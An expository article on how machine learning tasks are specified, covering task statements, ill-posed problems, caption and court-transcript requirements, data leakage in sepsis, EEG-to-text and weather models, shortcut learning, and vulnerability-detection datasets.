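# Defining the Problem in Machine Learning Research: Inputs, Outputs, Constraints and the Cost of Getting Them Wrong

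## What a machine learning task statement has to fix

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from data, whereas older methods relied on rules written by a programmer. Researchers organise most of their work around tasks, such as translating a sentence or transcribing speech. A task is an abstract description of which inputs should lead to which outputs. A task statement is the written specification of a task, and it should contain everything a stranger would need to build a system and test whether it works.

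A task statement can differ from the intended problem, which is whatever people want solved in the world. Suppose a team wants useful captions for deaf television viewers and writes down the task as "convert speech to text". It builds a system that does this very accurately, but the text reaches the screen ten seconds after the speech. The system performs the task as stated, but the team left the time limit out of the statement.

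### Mitchell's definition and the formal statement

A common textbook definition of learning comes from Tom Mitchell (1997), in the lecture slides for his textbook *Machine Learning*. A program learns if its performance at some task T, as measured by P, improves with experience E. In his checkers example, T is playing the game, P could be the percentage of games won, and E could be practice games that the program plays against itself. Without all three, the sentence "the program learns" has no definite meaning. If P were the average length of a game, the same program with the same practice might not count as learning.

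For supervised learning, in which a program trains on examples with the right answers attached, textbooks make the definition mathematical with four symbols. X is the input space, the set of everything the system could receive. Y is the output space, the set of everything it could answer. D is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), and it describes which cases turn up, how often, and with which right answer. The loss function ℓ assigns a number to each mistake, so that ℓ(f(x), y) is the cost of answering f(x) when the right answer is y. The system itself is a function f from X to Y, and the aim is to make its expected loss small:

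R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Researchers cannot compute R(f) directly because they do not know D. Instead, they average the loss over a finite sample of n test examples. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a system that gets 70 of 1,000 test images wrong has an average loss of 0.07. That figure is a fair estimate of R(f) only if the test examples are independent draws from D.

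### Tasks and the datasets that stand for them

*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori et al., 2021), a review of how machine learning evaluations go wrong, distinguishes tasks from learning problems. A learning problem is one dataset of input-output pairs together with one metric, and it needs no reference to anything outside itself. An example is the set of images from the 2012 ImageNet competition, scored by how often a system's top guess matches the label. A task, such as image classification, exists apart from any dataset and need not have a single true definition. Tasks form a hierarchy, with "image classification" above "animal classification", which is above "dog versus cat". ImageNet can stand for image classification, and so can MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the review's terms, a benchmark is a learning problem that people present as an indicator of progress on a task.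 Accuracy on ImageNet is therefore a result about the learning problem, and any claim about the task needs further argument.

*Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) describes the same gap by distinguishing two ways to specify a task. An intensional description states the mapping in words, usually informal ones that rely on outside concepts such as "translation". An extensional description is a dataset of examples of the mapping. To get from words to examples, somebody has to write instructions for the people who supply the answers. Schlangen's example is entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators judge whether a situation that sentence A describes well could normally also be described by sentence B. Including the word "normally" is a choice that a logician would not have made.

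Schlangen proposes two checks on a dataset. Verifying it means confirming that each input-output pair is correct according to the task's description in words. Validating it means arguing that the pairs as a whole represent the task well. If the task is image description in general, a set of giraffe photographs with accurate captions passes verification but fails validation, though it may serve well for describing giraffes.

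### Ill-defined and ill-posed problems

Problem statements can be faulty in more than one way, and two terms for these faults are easy to confuse. Hu and Qu (2020) give both definitions in *Generalized Constraints as A New Mathematical Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. Under the definition they take from Lynch and colleagues, a problem is ill-defined when essential concepts, relations or solution criteria are missing, vague or intractable, so that the solver must reframe it and other people may dispute the reframing. "Write a good summary of this article" is ill-defined in this sense.

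"Ill-posed" is a term from mathematics. Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a well-posed problem in 1902: a solution exists, it is unique, and it changes continuously with the data (the last condition often goes by the name of stability). A problem that breaks any of them is ill-posed. A small example of each failure:

- Existence. Find a straight line through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 3). The line through (0, 0) and (1, 1) has height 2 at x = 2, so no line passes through all three.
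- Uniqueness. Find a curve through (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both y = x and y = x² qualify, and at x = 2 they give 2 and 4.
- Stability. Given a number c, find the smallest x, zero or above, for which c·x = c. If c is 0.001, only x = 1 works. If c is 0, every x works and the smallest is 0. However close c comes to zero, the answer stays at 1, and then it jumps.

A problem related to the stability failure is more common in practice. The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2 have the solution x = 2, y = 0. Changing the last number to 2.0001 changes the solution to x = 1, y = 1. The answer varies continuously with the data, but it changes ten thousand times as much. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-conditioned, and with measured data it causes much the same trouble as instability.

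All of these examples are well defined, because the question is clear and anyone can check a proposed answer. The uniqueness failure is normal in machine learning, since many functions agree on any finite set of training examples and disagree elsewhere. The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a preference for, say, smooth functions or functions with few active terms. In the example above, preferring the lowest-degree curve selects y = x. An ill-defined problem instead needs a decision by somebody who knows what the answer is for.

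Teaching materials blur the distinction between well-posed and well-defined problems. *Machine Learning CSE 574* (2004), a set of course slides, introduces Mitchell's definition under the heading "Well-Posed Learning Problems", then refers to a "Well-defined Learning Problem" on the next slide. Naming T, P and E helps define a problem but does not ensure that it meets Hadamard's conditions.

Jakovác and Telcs (2026), in *Cognitive Schemas, Laws and Tasks*, offer a classification that covers parts of both ideas. They represent a task by a context, given facts, unknowns and constraints. The task is inconsistent if nothing satisfies the constraints, and underdetermined if several incompatible answers do. These correspond to failures of Hadamard's existence and uniqueness conditions, but the scheme has no counterpart to stability. The remaining category, contextual insufficiency, applies when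 the representation lacks a distinction that the real question depends on, as when someone needs a distance and the data record only which objects are adjacent.

In one of Jakovác and Telcs's examples, B is next to A, C is next to B, and the question is whether A is next to C. We can't tell without knowing the seating, because the answer would be no on a bench and yes around a table for three. Whether a chain of neighbours connects A to C does have a definite answer, but they point out that this is a new question about a new relation. Anyone who needs clean labels may be tempted to substitute it for the original question.

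The paper is conceptual and rests on small worked cases, but it makes a useful practical distinction. Inspecting the formal task can reveal a contradiction or an ambiguity, but only comparing the task with what people meant by it can reveal contextual insufficiency. Checking a dataset against itself will therefore not reveal contextual insufficiency.

### Five entries, filled in for speech

A full task statement has five entries. The inputs entry lists what the system receives and when each piece becomes available. The outputs entry gives the form of the answer and the rule for choosing between candidate answers. The cases covered are the range of situations in which the system has to work. The operating constraints are limits on how the system may reach its answer, such as a deadline, a computing budget or a ban on human help (an important issue in self-driving). The success check is the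 procedure for deciding whether an output counts as a solution.

Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, use speech recognition as their example of a task described in words, in which the output is a transcription of the input audio. Professional transcribers work from much longer descriptions. The US rule for television captions is in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, and the British regulator Ofcom publishes guidelines for broadcasters. Ofcom's earlier decision on live subtitles, *Measuring the quality of live*, set out what broadcasters had to measure. The Judicial Conference's *Guide to Judiciary Policy* prescribes the content of a transcript for US federal courts, and *Federal Court Reporting Program* lists the delivery times. These documents supply the five entries for two kinds of transcription.

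| Entry | Live television captions | Official court transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, and when | Sound up to the present moment, plus any script or special vocabulary obtained beforehand | The complete sound recording or stenographic notes |
| Outputs | The spoken words, with speakers, music and sound effects; some paraphrase when time is short | All words, with grammar as spoken; "uhms and ahs" normally omitted; every speaker identified |
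| Cases covered | Live programmes, including news, chat shows and sport | Everything on the record, even remarks the judge orders struck; no private conversations |
| Operating constraints | In Britain, an average delay of at most 4.5 seconds; text slow enough to read | Delivery by the deadline the buyer pays for; the faster classes are 14 days, seven days, the next morning and two hours, each dearer than the one before |
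| Success check | Speed, delay, and the number and type of errors, measured on samples | A signed certificate that the transcript is correct |

The outputs entry may need more detail than it appears to, including the style of the output. *Reverb* (2024), a report on speech recognition software from the transcription company Rev, shows one utterance in several styles. The verbatim version begins "and and if you if you try and understand which ones", and the non-verbatim version begins "and if you try and understand which ones". The usual metric, word error rate, is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. If the verbatim opening is the reference, the non-verbatim version lacks 3 of 11 words, an error rate of 27%. If the non-verbatim opening is the reference, the verbatim version has 3 extra words against 8, an error rate of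 37.5%. Each version would have no errors against a reference in its own style. For captions, Rev found that readers preferred a style halfway between the two.

The choice of reference also changes which system looks best. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) reports a test of 11 speech recognisers on recordings with labelled stuttering, in which the rankings shifted substantially depending on whether the systems were scored against what speakers literally uttered or what they intended to say. A court transcript fits neither reference exactly, because the Judicial Conference wants false starts and stutters left out unless omitting them could change a statement's meaning. Applying that rule requires a judgement about meaning that a word count does not provide.

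Preparing the text before scoring can also remove part of the task. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) improves on a single error rate by keeping separate rates for verbatim and intended transcripts, but its metrics apply to lower-case text without punctuation, so a system could omit every question mark without affecting its score. The American caption rule and the court guide both require correct punctuation. Jakovác and Telcs prove that distinctions can be discarded without changing a task's solutions if the constraints do not depend on them, but these constraints do depend on punctuation.

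Even a carefully worded instruction can be interpreted in different ways. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) compares transcripts of the same recordings of African American English and finds that they differ in grammar as well as in fillers. One possible source is the instruction in Rev's style guide to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". A transcriber who knows the dialect may consider its grammar part of that integrity, while another may correct it. The court guide avoids this ambiguity by requiring transcribers to keep the grammar as spoken.

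### What a deadline changes

A live speech recogniser has to output words before the rest of the sentence arrives. In the *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026), a recogniser working at a delay of 400 milliseconds had an English word error rate of 13.38%, against 11.78% when it could use the whole recording. This gap narrows as the permitted delay grows. *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) describes a model that matches Whisper, a widely used recogniser that works on complete recordings, at a delay of 480 milliseconds and surpasses it at 960. Ofcom's limit of 4.5 seconds allows much more time than these delays. That limit is a policy choice and has changed over time. BBC News' *Live TV subtitling is 'too slow', Ofcom says* reported a recommended maximum of three seconds and a measured average of 5.6.

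A task statement also has to fix the point from which latency is measured. The method in *Decode Early, Verify Late* (Kim, 2026) drafts a transcript during speech and checks the latest draft against the complete audio once the speaker stops. Error rates stay within 0.13 percentage points of those for whole recordings, and with one of the models the final text arrives a median of 22 to 26 milliseconds after the end of the turn. For a voice assistant, which replies when the user has finished, this nearly removes the trade-off between speed and accuracy. But someone reading captions during a two-minute monologue would see unchecked drafts for most of it.

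The point at which timing stops can be just as hard to define. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a comparison of dictation services, measures the wait until each service's last message. For some services that message is the final text, for others it is an end-of-session notice, and for Deepgram it is the closing of the connection. Subtracting network travel time moved Deepgram from seventh place to third.

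Courts have dealt with the deadline by treating the fast version as a separate product. Since 1996 the Judicial Conference has recognised a "realtime unedited transcript", a draft that a certified reporter delivers during the proceedings or immediately after they adjourn. The same reporter transcribes the same speech, but according to *Realtime Court Reporting Procedures*, the draft is not the official transcript and nobody may file it for any reason.

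### What the formal statement leaves blank

Compared with the five entries, the formal statement of X, Y, D and ℓ specifies rather little. X gives the type of input, here a sound recording, but not when each part of it becomes available. Y is the set of all possible texts, so it contains both the verbatim and the tidy transcript. The right answers in D determine which one is wanted, and in practice these depend on the annotators' instructions. D is also supposed to define which cases are covered, but nobody writes D down. Researchers collect a dataset and treat it as a sample from some distribution, so whether that distribution includes chat shows or only newsreaders depends on what they collected.

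The notation has no symbol for operating constraints. A function only pairs inputs with outputs, so a captioner that answers in half a second and one that takes two weeks are the same f if they produce the same text. The loss covers only part of the success check. Word error rate counts a missing "the" and a missing "not" equally, whereas Ofcom's scheme distinguishes minor spelling errors from factually misleading subtitles. A court's certificate also makes a person answerable for the result, which no loss function includes.

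The formalism can be extended to cover these requirements. Researchers can define X as the audio received so far, restrict f to functions that run within a given time, and add a term to the loss for each second of delay, and some do. Hu and Qu call the conversion of such requirements from ordinary language into symbols "constraint mathematization" and consider it one of the hard parts of modelling. But the four symbols do not prompt researchers to add these requirements. To penalize delay, they must also decide how many errors a second of delay is worth. Ofcom's guidelines imply that no single value would work, since they allow broadcasters to put accuracy ahead of speed for news and emergency announcements, while asking them in general to keep both delays and errors as low as they can.

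## Inputs: what the system may see, and when

Inputs arrive at different times, which is easy to forget when working with a dataset. A finished hospital record contains the admission notes, laboratory results, treatments and discharge date, but a system running at the bedside has only what has arrived so far. If researchers score a model on the finished record without saying when its answer is due, the score may depend on information that a working system would not yet have.

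### When an input is legitimate

An input is legitimate if a working system would have it by the time the answer is due. Let t be the time the answer is due, and let a(v) be the time a value v first reaches the system. Then v is legitimate only if a(v) ≤ t. A value that would never reach a working system is not legitimate for any t.

The time attached to a value is often a poor guide to a(v). Suppose a nurse draws blood at 9:00, the laboratory reports the result at 10:30, and the hospital's database files it under 9:00. If a researcher wants a model to answer at 10:00 and keeps everything dated before then, the inputs will include a result that did not yet exist.

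This fault is usually called leakage. In *Leakage in data mining*, Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012) define it as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". Their definition depends on an explicit statement of the modelling goal, so nobody can tell whether a value leaks by inspecting the data alone. To prevent leakage, they recommend managing data in a disciplined way and then applying what they call a learn-predict separation. A team can enforce the timing rule by storing a(v) with each value and having software check the inequality. The paper also describes ways to detect leakage in data that somebody else collected, where a(v) may be missing.

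Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, use the word "leakage" more broadly and distinguish eight types. Four come from failing to keep training and test data apart: having no test set, processing both sets together, using the test set to choose features, and leaving duplicates across the two. Three come from a test set that does not match the scientific claim, because it predates the training data, shares patients or other units with it, or samples the wrong cases. The last type is the use of an illegitimate feature, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure and included the use of blood-pressure drugs among its inputs. A doctor assessing a new patient would not have that information, and if the patient were already taking the drugs, there would be little left to predict. Kapoor and Narayanan do not subdivide this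 type, because judging whether a feature is legitimate requires knowledge of the field.

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their running list at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 papers in 30 fields as of its May 2024 update. They describe the survey's count as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read papers without checking the code. But the list's total covers all eight types of leakage, and only seven of its 41 reviews mention illegitimate features. One of those seven, on law, found some pitfall in 156 of 171 papers.

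The effect of leakage on scores varies widely. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in medicine), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. In the experiments of *Which leakage types actually matter?*, normalising the data before splitting it changed the AUC by no more than 0.001. Kapoor and Narayanan found much larger effects when they re-analysed 12 papers on predicting civil war. Four of the 12 claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method, and those same four had leakage. One had used proxies for the outcome as inputs. Another had reused a dataset with missing values already filled in, and correcting the error cut the complex models' lead from 0.14 to 0.01.

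### Brain signals and the correct preceding words

EEG-to-text researchers hope to help people who cannot speak by turning electrical signals from the scalp into sentences. Most of their systems include a language model that writes one word at a time, each depending on the words before it. During training, developers usually feed in the correct preceding words instead of the model's own guesses, a technique called teacher forcing. The training data contain these words, but a patient's device would not have them, because they are part of the sentence it is supposed to produce.

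Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, found that earlier studies had left teacher forcing on during evaluation. They re-tested a well-known system with and without teacher forcing, using ZuCo, a public collection of recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. They also trained and tested the system on random numbers in place of brain signals. The table gives the system's BLEU-1 scores, which measure roughly what percentage of the output's words also occur in the correct sentence.

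| Training input | Test input | Score with correct preceding words | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| EEG | Random numbers | 39.34 | 13.87 |
| Random numbers | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| Random numbers | Random numbers | 39.69 | 14.22 |

Giving the system the correct preceding words, which is called teacher forcing, nearly tripled the score, and the EEG signals added nothing to it. For one lukewarm film review, the system with teacher forcing produced the same garbled line whether it had EEG or noise, including the words "a a bad good movie". Without teacher forcing, the EEG version produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946", and the noise version produced text about someone's education at the University of Virginia.

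Correcting the first fault would not have exposed the second. A team that only switched off teacher forcing would have reported a score of about 14, which readers might have taken for a modest success. Only the comparison with noise shows that the 14 points come from the language model's general tendencies.

T5, one of the other language models Jo and colleagues tried, did score slightly higher on EEG than on noise without teacher forcing, at 16.64 against 15.54. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the noise comparison on ZuCo with eight models, including T5, and found no statistically distinguishable difference for any of them.

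ZuCo also divides its signals by word, using an eye tracker that recorded which printed word the reader was looking at. A patient composing a sentence has no printed words to look at, so a working device could not divide the signals this way.

Zhang and colleagues propose a new dataset, COFETT, in which participants silently recall sentences they have just read and repeat the same sentences over several days. The models now compute a vector from the EEG instead of producing text, and researchers measure how well it correlates with a vector representing the sentence. The models are not given any of the correct words. The correlations were between 0.09 and 0.17 with EEG and between 0.01 and 0.07 with noise. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that EEG holds decodable language, but there are two reasons for caution. For all eight models, the noise figures match those for ZuCo to two decimal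 places, which would be very unlikely if they came from separate runs. And because the training and test recordings come from different sessions with repeated sentences, a model may only need to recognise a sentence from training, which is a narrower task than writing down whatever a patient has in mind.

### Sepsis alerts that follow the doctor

In the EEG case, nobody could defend the extra input. Hospital data are harder to judge, because an input can be in the record before the prediction is made and still reveal the answer.

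Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better with early treatment. In 2018, Epic Systems, a health-record software company, released a model that repeatedly scores each inpatient's risk of developing sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested the model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each stay, they took the highest score the model gave before a cutoff, and they varied that cutoff.

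| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that clinicians were acting | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of action were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 84.8% of the sepsis stays, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Researchers usually report something like the middle row, because they consider a prediction early enough if it comes before the criteria are met. When Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before any such order, the model did no better than guessing.

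An antibiotic order is really in the record, and the model can read it as soon as a doctor enters it. Whether it is legitimate depends on t. If the hospital wants to count its sepsis cases for a yearly report, the order is a perfectly good input. If it wants to warn doctors about patients they do not yet suspect, the answer is due before the order exists. (A self-driving model that receives the car's own speed raises a similar difficulty, because the speed partly reflects what the driver has already decided.)

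Other evidence suggests that the usual deadline is too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians, who read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time under Sepsis-3, a standard definition of sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that Epic's alerts had a median lead time of 0 minutes in two county emergency departments.

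Some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 occurs because the record contains less information early in a stay. The median number of orders was 22 at the first sign of action and 79 when the criteria were met. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, suggests that earliness alone may account for more than half of the loss. The rest is consistent with a model that relies on clinicians' orders, although the two models differ in other ways and the data come from one hospital. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's, a hospital trade publication, that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and published positive effects on patients. Those results concern whether alerts improve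 care, which Kamran and colleagues did not measure.

Epic released a second version in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 when they counted scores up to the onset of sepsis, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they stopped at the first sign that clinicians were acting. In the cases it caught, it was ahead of the clinicians by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version still uses medication administration as an input. Checking the list of inputs would therefore not have distinguished the two versions, but changing the cut-off for counting scores does.

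The new version also has an availability problem, because its scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count has come back. Epic recommends ignoring them until then. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a result. These patients accounted for 30.1% of all sepsis encounters at Michigan, and the AUROC does not cover them. As of August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still ran the older model.

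### Weather forecasts started from reanalysis

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere at one moment, called an analysis. Forecasting centres compute it by combining observations with a short forecast from the previous run. A reanalysis applies the same method to past dates, without the time pressure of a live forecast. Most machine-learned weather models train on ERA5, the most widely used reanalysis, produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) noted that the developers of all the latest machine-learned models claimed to outperform ECMWF's own physics-based model on various measures. Those developers had generally started their test forecasts from ERA5 as well.

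Starting a test forecast from ERA5 gives the model observations that it would not have in live use, as *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for such models, explains. ERA5 processes observations in 12-hour blocks, one of which runs from 21:00 to 09:00, so its estimate for midnight draws on observations from as late as 09:00. The analysis that ECMWF uses for live forecasts at midnight includes observations only up to 03:00. A midnight test forecast from ERA5 therefore has six extra hours of observations, and its prediction for 06:00 is of weather that its starting state already partly reflects.

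The advantage seems to be modest. For forecasts that start at 06:00 or 18:00, ERA5 also includes observations from only three hours ahead. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, had errors up to 5% larger when started at those times than at midnight or noon. Rasp and colleagues nevertheless kept midnight and noon as the benchmark's starting times, because important comparison forecasts existed only for those. They also included a physics-based forecast that starts from ERA5, so that machine-learned models could be compared with at least one forecast that had the same extra observations.

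Switching to the live analysis introduces a second effect, because models trained on ERA5 can be at a disadvantage when started from other data. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) starts its models from ERA5 for this reason, while acknowledging that ERA5 is not available when a real forecast is due. That may be sensible for comparing model designs, but a forecaster would face the disadvantage, so a claim about practical forecasting has to include it. *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction* (2023) tried to estimate the effect of using live data by starting from a coarser version of ERA5, and found noticeably worse forecasts. The coarser version was still a reanalysis, so the experiment measured the effect of lower resolution but did not remove the extra observations. *The rise of data-driven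 weather forecasting* (2023) made a cleaner comparison by running a machine-learned model and ECMWF's operational forecast from the same starting state for the first time.

Operational models now use legitimate inputs. ECMWF's machine-learned system, AIFS, became operational on 25 February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). Its developers train it on ERA5 and then fine-tune it on live analyses. Version 2 entered service on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). According to ECMWF's technical notes, the ensemble version, which produces a range of possible forecasts, starts from the same operational conditions as the main run of the physics-based ensemble.

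Live inputs change, whereas ERA5 comes from one fixed version of the software. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which describes a version for forecasts several weeks ahead, notes that fine-tuning makes a model's skill depend on the source of its starting state. ECMWF had trouble with this in 2025, when AIFS, after a good start, began to produce blobs of rain far from any real weather system, a fault staff nicknamed "rain pox". An ECMWF presentation (2026) lists among the causes a change in the initial soil moisture after an upgrade to the physics-based system. A corrected AIFS followed in August 2025. When the next upgrade changed the starting analysis again in May 2026, Chantry, Clare and colleagues had to try several ways of retraining the model to suit it (*Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, 2026). The task statement for such a system should name the input product, its version and the time at which it becomes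 available, because "the current state of the atmosphere" is too vague.

### Questions that need no picture

The opposite fault occurs when a system can do well without an input that the task was meant to require. The best-known case is visual question answering, in which a system receives a photograph and a question about it. As Schlangen recounts, the first large dataset for this task appeared in 2015, and researchers soon found that models could perform competitively on it without the photographs. The wording of the questions alone made many answers predictable.

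In a simplified example from Schlangen, a dataset consists of true and false statements about images, and the true ones are exactly those that mention giraffes. A program that checks for the word "giraffe" will score 100% without using the images. Checking the labels one at a time would not reveal the problem, because every label may be correct.

In 2017 Goyal and colleagues produced a less biased version of the question-answering dataset by pairing each question with similar images that call for different answers. If every yes-or-no question appears with one "yes" image and one "no" image, a program that ignores the images must give the same answer both times and will score exactly 50%. The score is harder to calculate for open questions, but giving the same answer for both images still lowers it.

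### The input-removal test

Researchers can look for this fault in almost any dataset. A careful version of the test has six steps:

1. Name the input that the task is supposed to need, and say why it should be necessary.
2. Work out what a deliberately ignorant system would score, for instance by always giving the most common answer.
3. Replace the input with something in the same format that carries no information about the answer, such as a blank image or random numbers.
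4. Train a new model on the altered data and test it on altered data.
5. Take a model trained on the intact data and test that on altered data too.
6. Compare both results with the intact model's normal score and with the ignorant system's score, allowing for chance variation.

Steps 4 and 5 test different things. Training a model without the input shows how much of the task can be solved from the rest of the dataset. If that model beats the ignorant system, the data contain a shortcut, meaning a regularity that lets a model answer correctly without the ability the task was meant to require. Testing the intact model on altered data shows whether that particular model uses the input. If its score doesn't change, it was not using the input. A lower score is harder to interpret, since a model may fail on a blank image only because its training data contained none. Jo and colleagues' result is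 so clear because they ran both kinds of test.

The replacement in step 3 can still carry information about the original input. Jo and colleagues used noise of the same length as the EEG recording, and because ZuCo's signals come in one piece per word, the noise still reveals how many words the sentence has. This did not affect their conclusion, because EEG and noise scored alike. In a dataset where length helped to predict the answer, noise of the same length would preserve that clue.

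A high score without the input proves that a shortcut exists, but not that any other model uses it. In the giraffe example, one model might examine the images while another checks for the word, and both would score 100%. To tell them apart, researchers need cases where the two methods disagree, such as a statement about a giraffe beside a photograph of an empty field. In the sepsis study, before patients met the criteria, Kamran and colleagues' comparison model scored 0.60 without access to any orders, and Epic's model scored 0.62 with them. Although these scores are close, the steeper fall in the Epic model's score at the earlier cut-off suggests that orders did matter to it.

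A low score without the input does not prove that the dataset is free of shortcuts. A different model might learn a shortcut that the first one did not. The input itself may also contain a shortcut. For example, if the giraffes in a set of photographs always stand on yellow grass, a model could identify them by the grass. Removing the whole image would remove the grass too, so the score would fall and the dataset would seem sound.

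When models score the same with and without an input, the input may still contain useful information. On ZuCo, equal scores show only that the models tested so far extracted nothing useful from the EEG. A better method might extract something, or the signal may hold too little information for any method to succeed, which is a separate fault in a task.

Schlangen cautions that a successful attack is primarily evidence against the dataset rather than the task, and that a better dataset might fix the problem. People may also need the intended ability even where a program does not, because they would never pick up the statistical patterns that the program exploits. A person answering questions about a photograph will normally look at it, so dataset designers can easily assume that a program must do the same.

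## When the input does not determine the answer

Even without leakage, an input may not contain enough information to determine the answer. Nobody yet knows whether the EEG recordings contain enough. Software vulnerability detection is a clearer case, because a person can read the input and check whether it determines the answer.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker misuse a program, for instance to crash it or read private data. Programmers divide code into functions, named blocks that other parts of the program call, usually passing in values known as arguments. The April 2025 revision of *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveys 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection, published in leading conferences and journals from 2020 to 2024. In 88% of them, the task was to take a single function and decide whether it contains a vulnerability.

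### One function in two programs

One example from Risse and colleagues is a function called ResizeOutputTensors, which cuts a block of numbers into equal slices. The caller sets the number of slices with an argument called num_splits. Before cutting, the function checks that the slices will come out even by dividing the size of the block by num_splits and looking at the remainder. If the size is 12 and num_splits is 3, the remainder is 0 and each slice has size 4. If num_splits is 0, the program crashes because it tries to divide by zero.

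Now suppose that two programs contain this function. In program A, every caller rejects zero before calling it. In program B, one caller reads num_splits from a file supplied by a user and passes it straight on. An attacker can crash program B with a file containing a zero, but the same file does nothing to program A. The text of the function is identical in both, yet the right label is "secure" in A and "vulnerable" in B. (The real function has an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so its own program was like B.)

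Let x be the text of the function and c its context, meaning the rest of the program and the conditions it runs under. The right label, y = g(x, c), depends on both. A model that receives only x has to give the same answer f(x) for both programs, so it will be wrong on one of them.

Software engineers knew about this problem long before machine learning researchers began working on the task. Developers of tools that analyse code without running it often attach a precondition to a function, such as "num_splits is not zero", and then look for callers that violate that precondition.

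### How often the context matters

To find out how common such cases are, two of the paper's authors spent more than 150 hours reading code. They drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three popular datasets, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. The makers of these datasets had labelled a function vulnerable if a security patch changed it. But patches also change functions for other reasons, and the two authors judged that only 151 of the 300 had caused a vulnerability.

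They then asked whether each of the 151 flaws could be identified from the function alone, and concluded that none could. Most of the flaws depended on what another function did or on which arguments the callers could pass. A few depended on type declarations, global settings or the machine running the program. The two readers worked independently and agreed on 98% of these judgements.

They also took 90 functions labelled secure and tried to invent a reasonable context in which each would be vulnerable, succeeding for 82. In total, the text alone did not determine the label for 233 of 241 functions (97%).

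The result for the secure functions is weaker than the result for the vulnerable ones. The flaw in a vulnerable function depended on a real context, whereas for a secure function the readers only had to imagine a context that would make it vulnerable, and such a context may be rare. The 82 successes therefore show that the label "secure" is uncertain, but not that it is hard to guess. The datasets are also mostly C code, and the proportion may differ in other languages.

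Even a reader with the whole program needs a convention for deciding which function to label vulnerable, because a check in either ResizeOutputTensors or each of its callers would prevent the division by zero. When a flaw could be fixed in either place, Risse and colleagues counted only the called function as vulnerable.

### Why models score well anyway

Researchers usually report an F1 score for this task. It has a maximum of 1 and combines precision, the share of flagged functions that are labelled vulnerable, with recall, the share of functions labelled vulnerable that the model flags. Some published scores are high, so Risse and colleagues tested how close a much simpler system could come to them. They trained a standard classifier using only the number of times each word occurred in a function, with no information about word order. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

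The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the score of an imaginary detector that sees the whole program and flags exactly the functions that are really vulnerable.

| Dataset | Really vulnerable, of 100 labelled so | Best published F1 | F1 from word counts | F1 of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 39 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Devign | 47 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
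| DiverseVul | 65 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.79 |

Word counts came close to the best published models on BigVul and Devign but failed on DiverseVul, so the paper's conclusion that simple models achieve comparable results holds for two of the three datasets.

A perfect detector would do badly on BigVul because many of the labels are wrong. It would flag 39 of every 100 functions labelled vulnerable, for a recall of 0.39. Even with no false alarms, its F1 would be 2 × 0.39 / (1 + 0.39) = 0.56. This estimate is rough, since it rests on a sample of 100 and assumes that every function labelled secure really is. But a model that scores 0.96 on BigVul must be very good at predicting which functions a security patch changed, including many that have no flaw.

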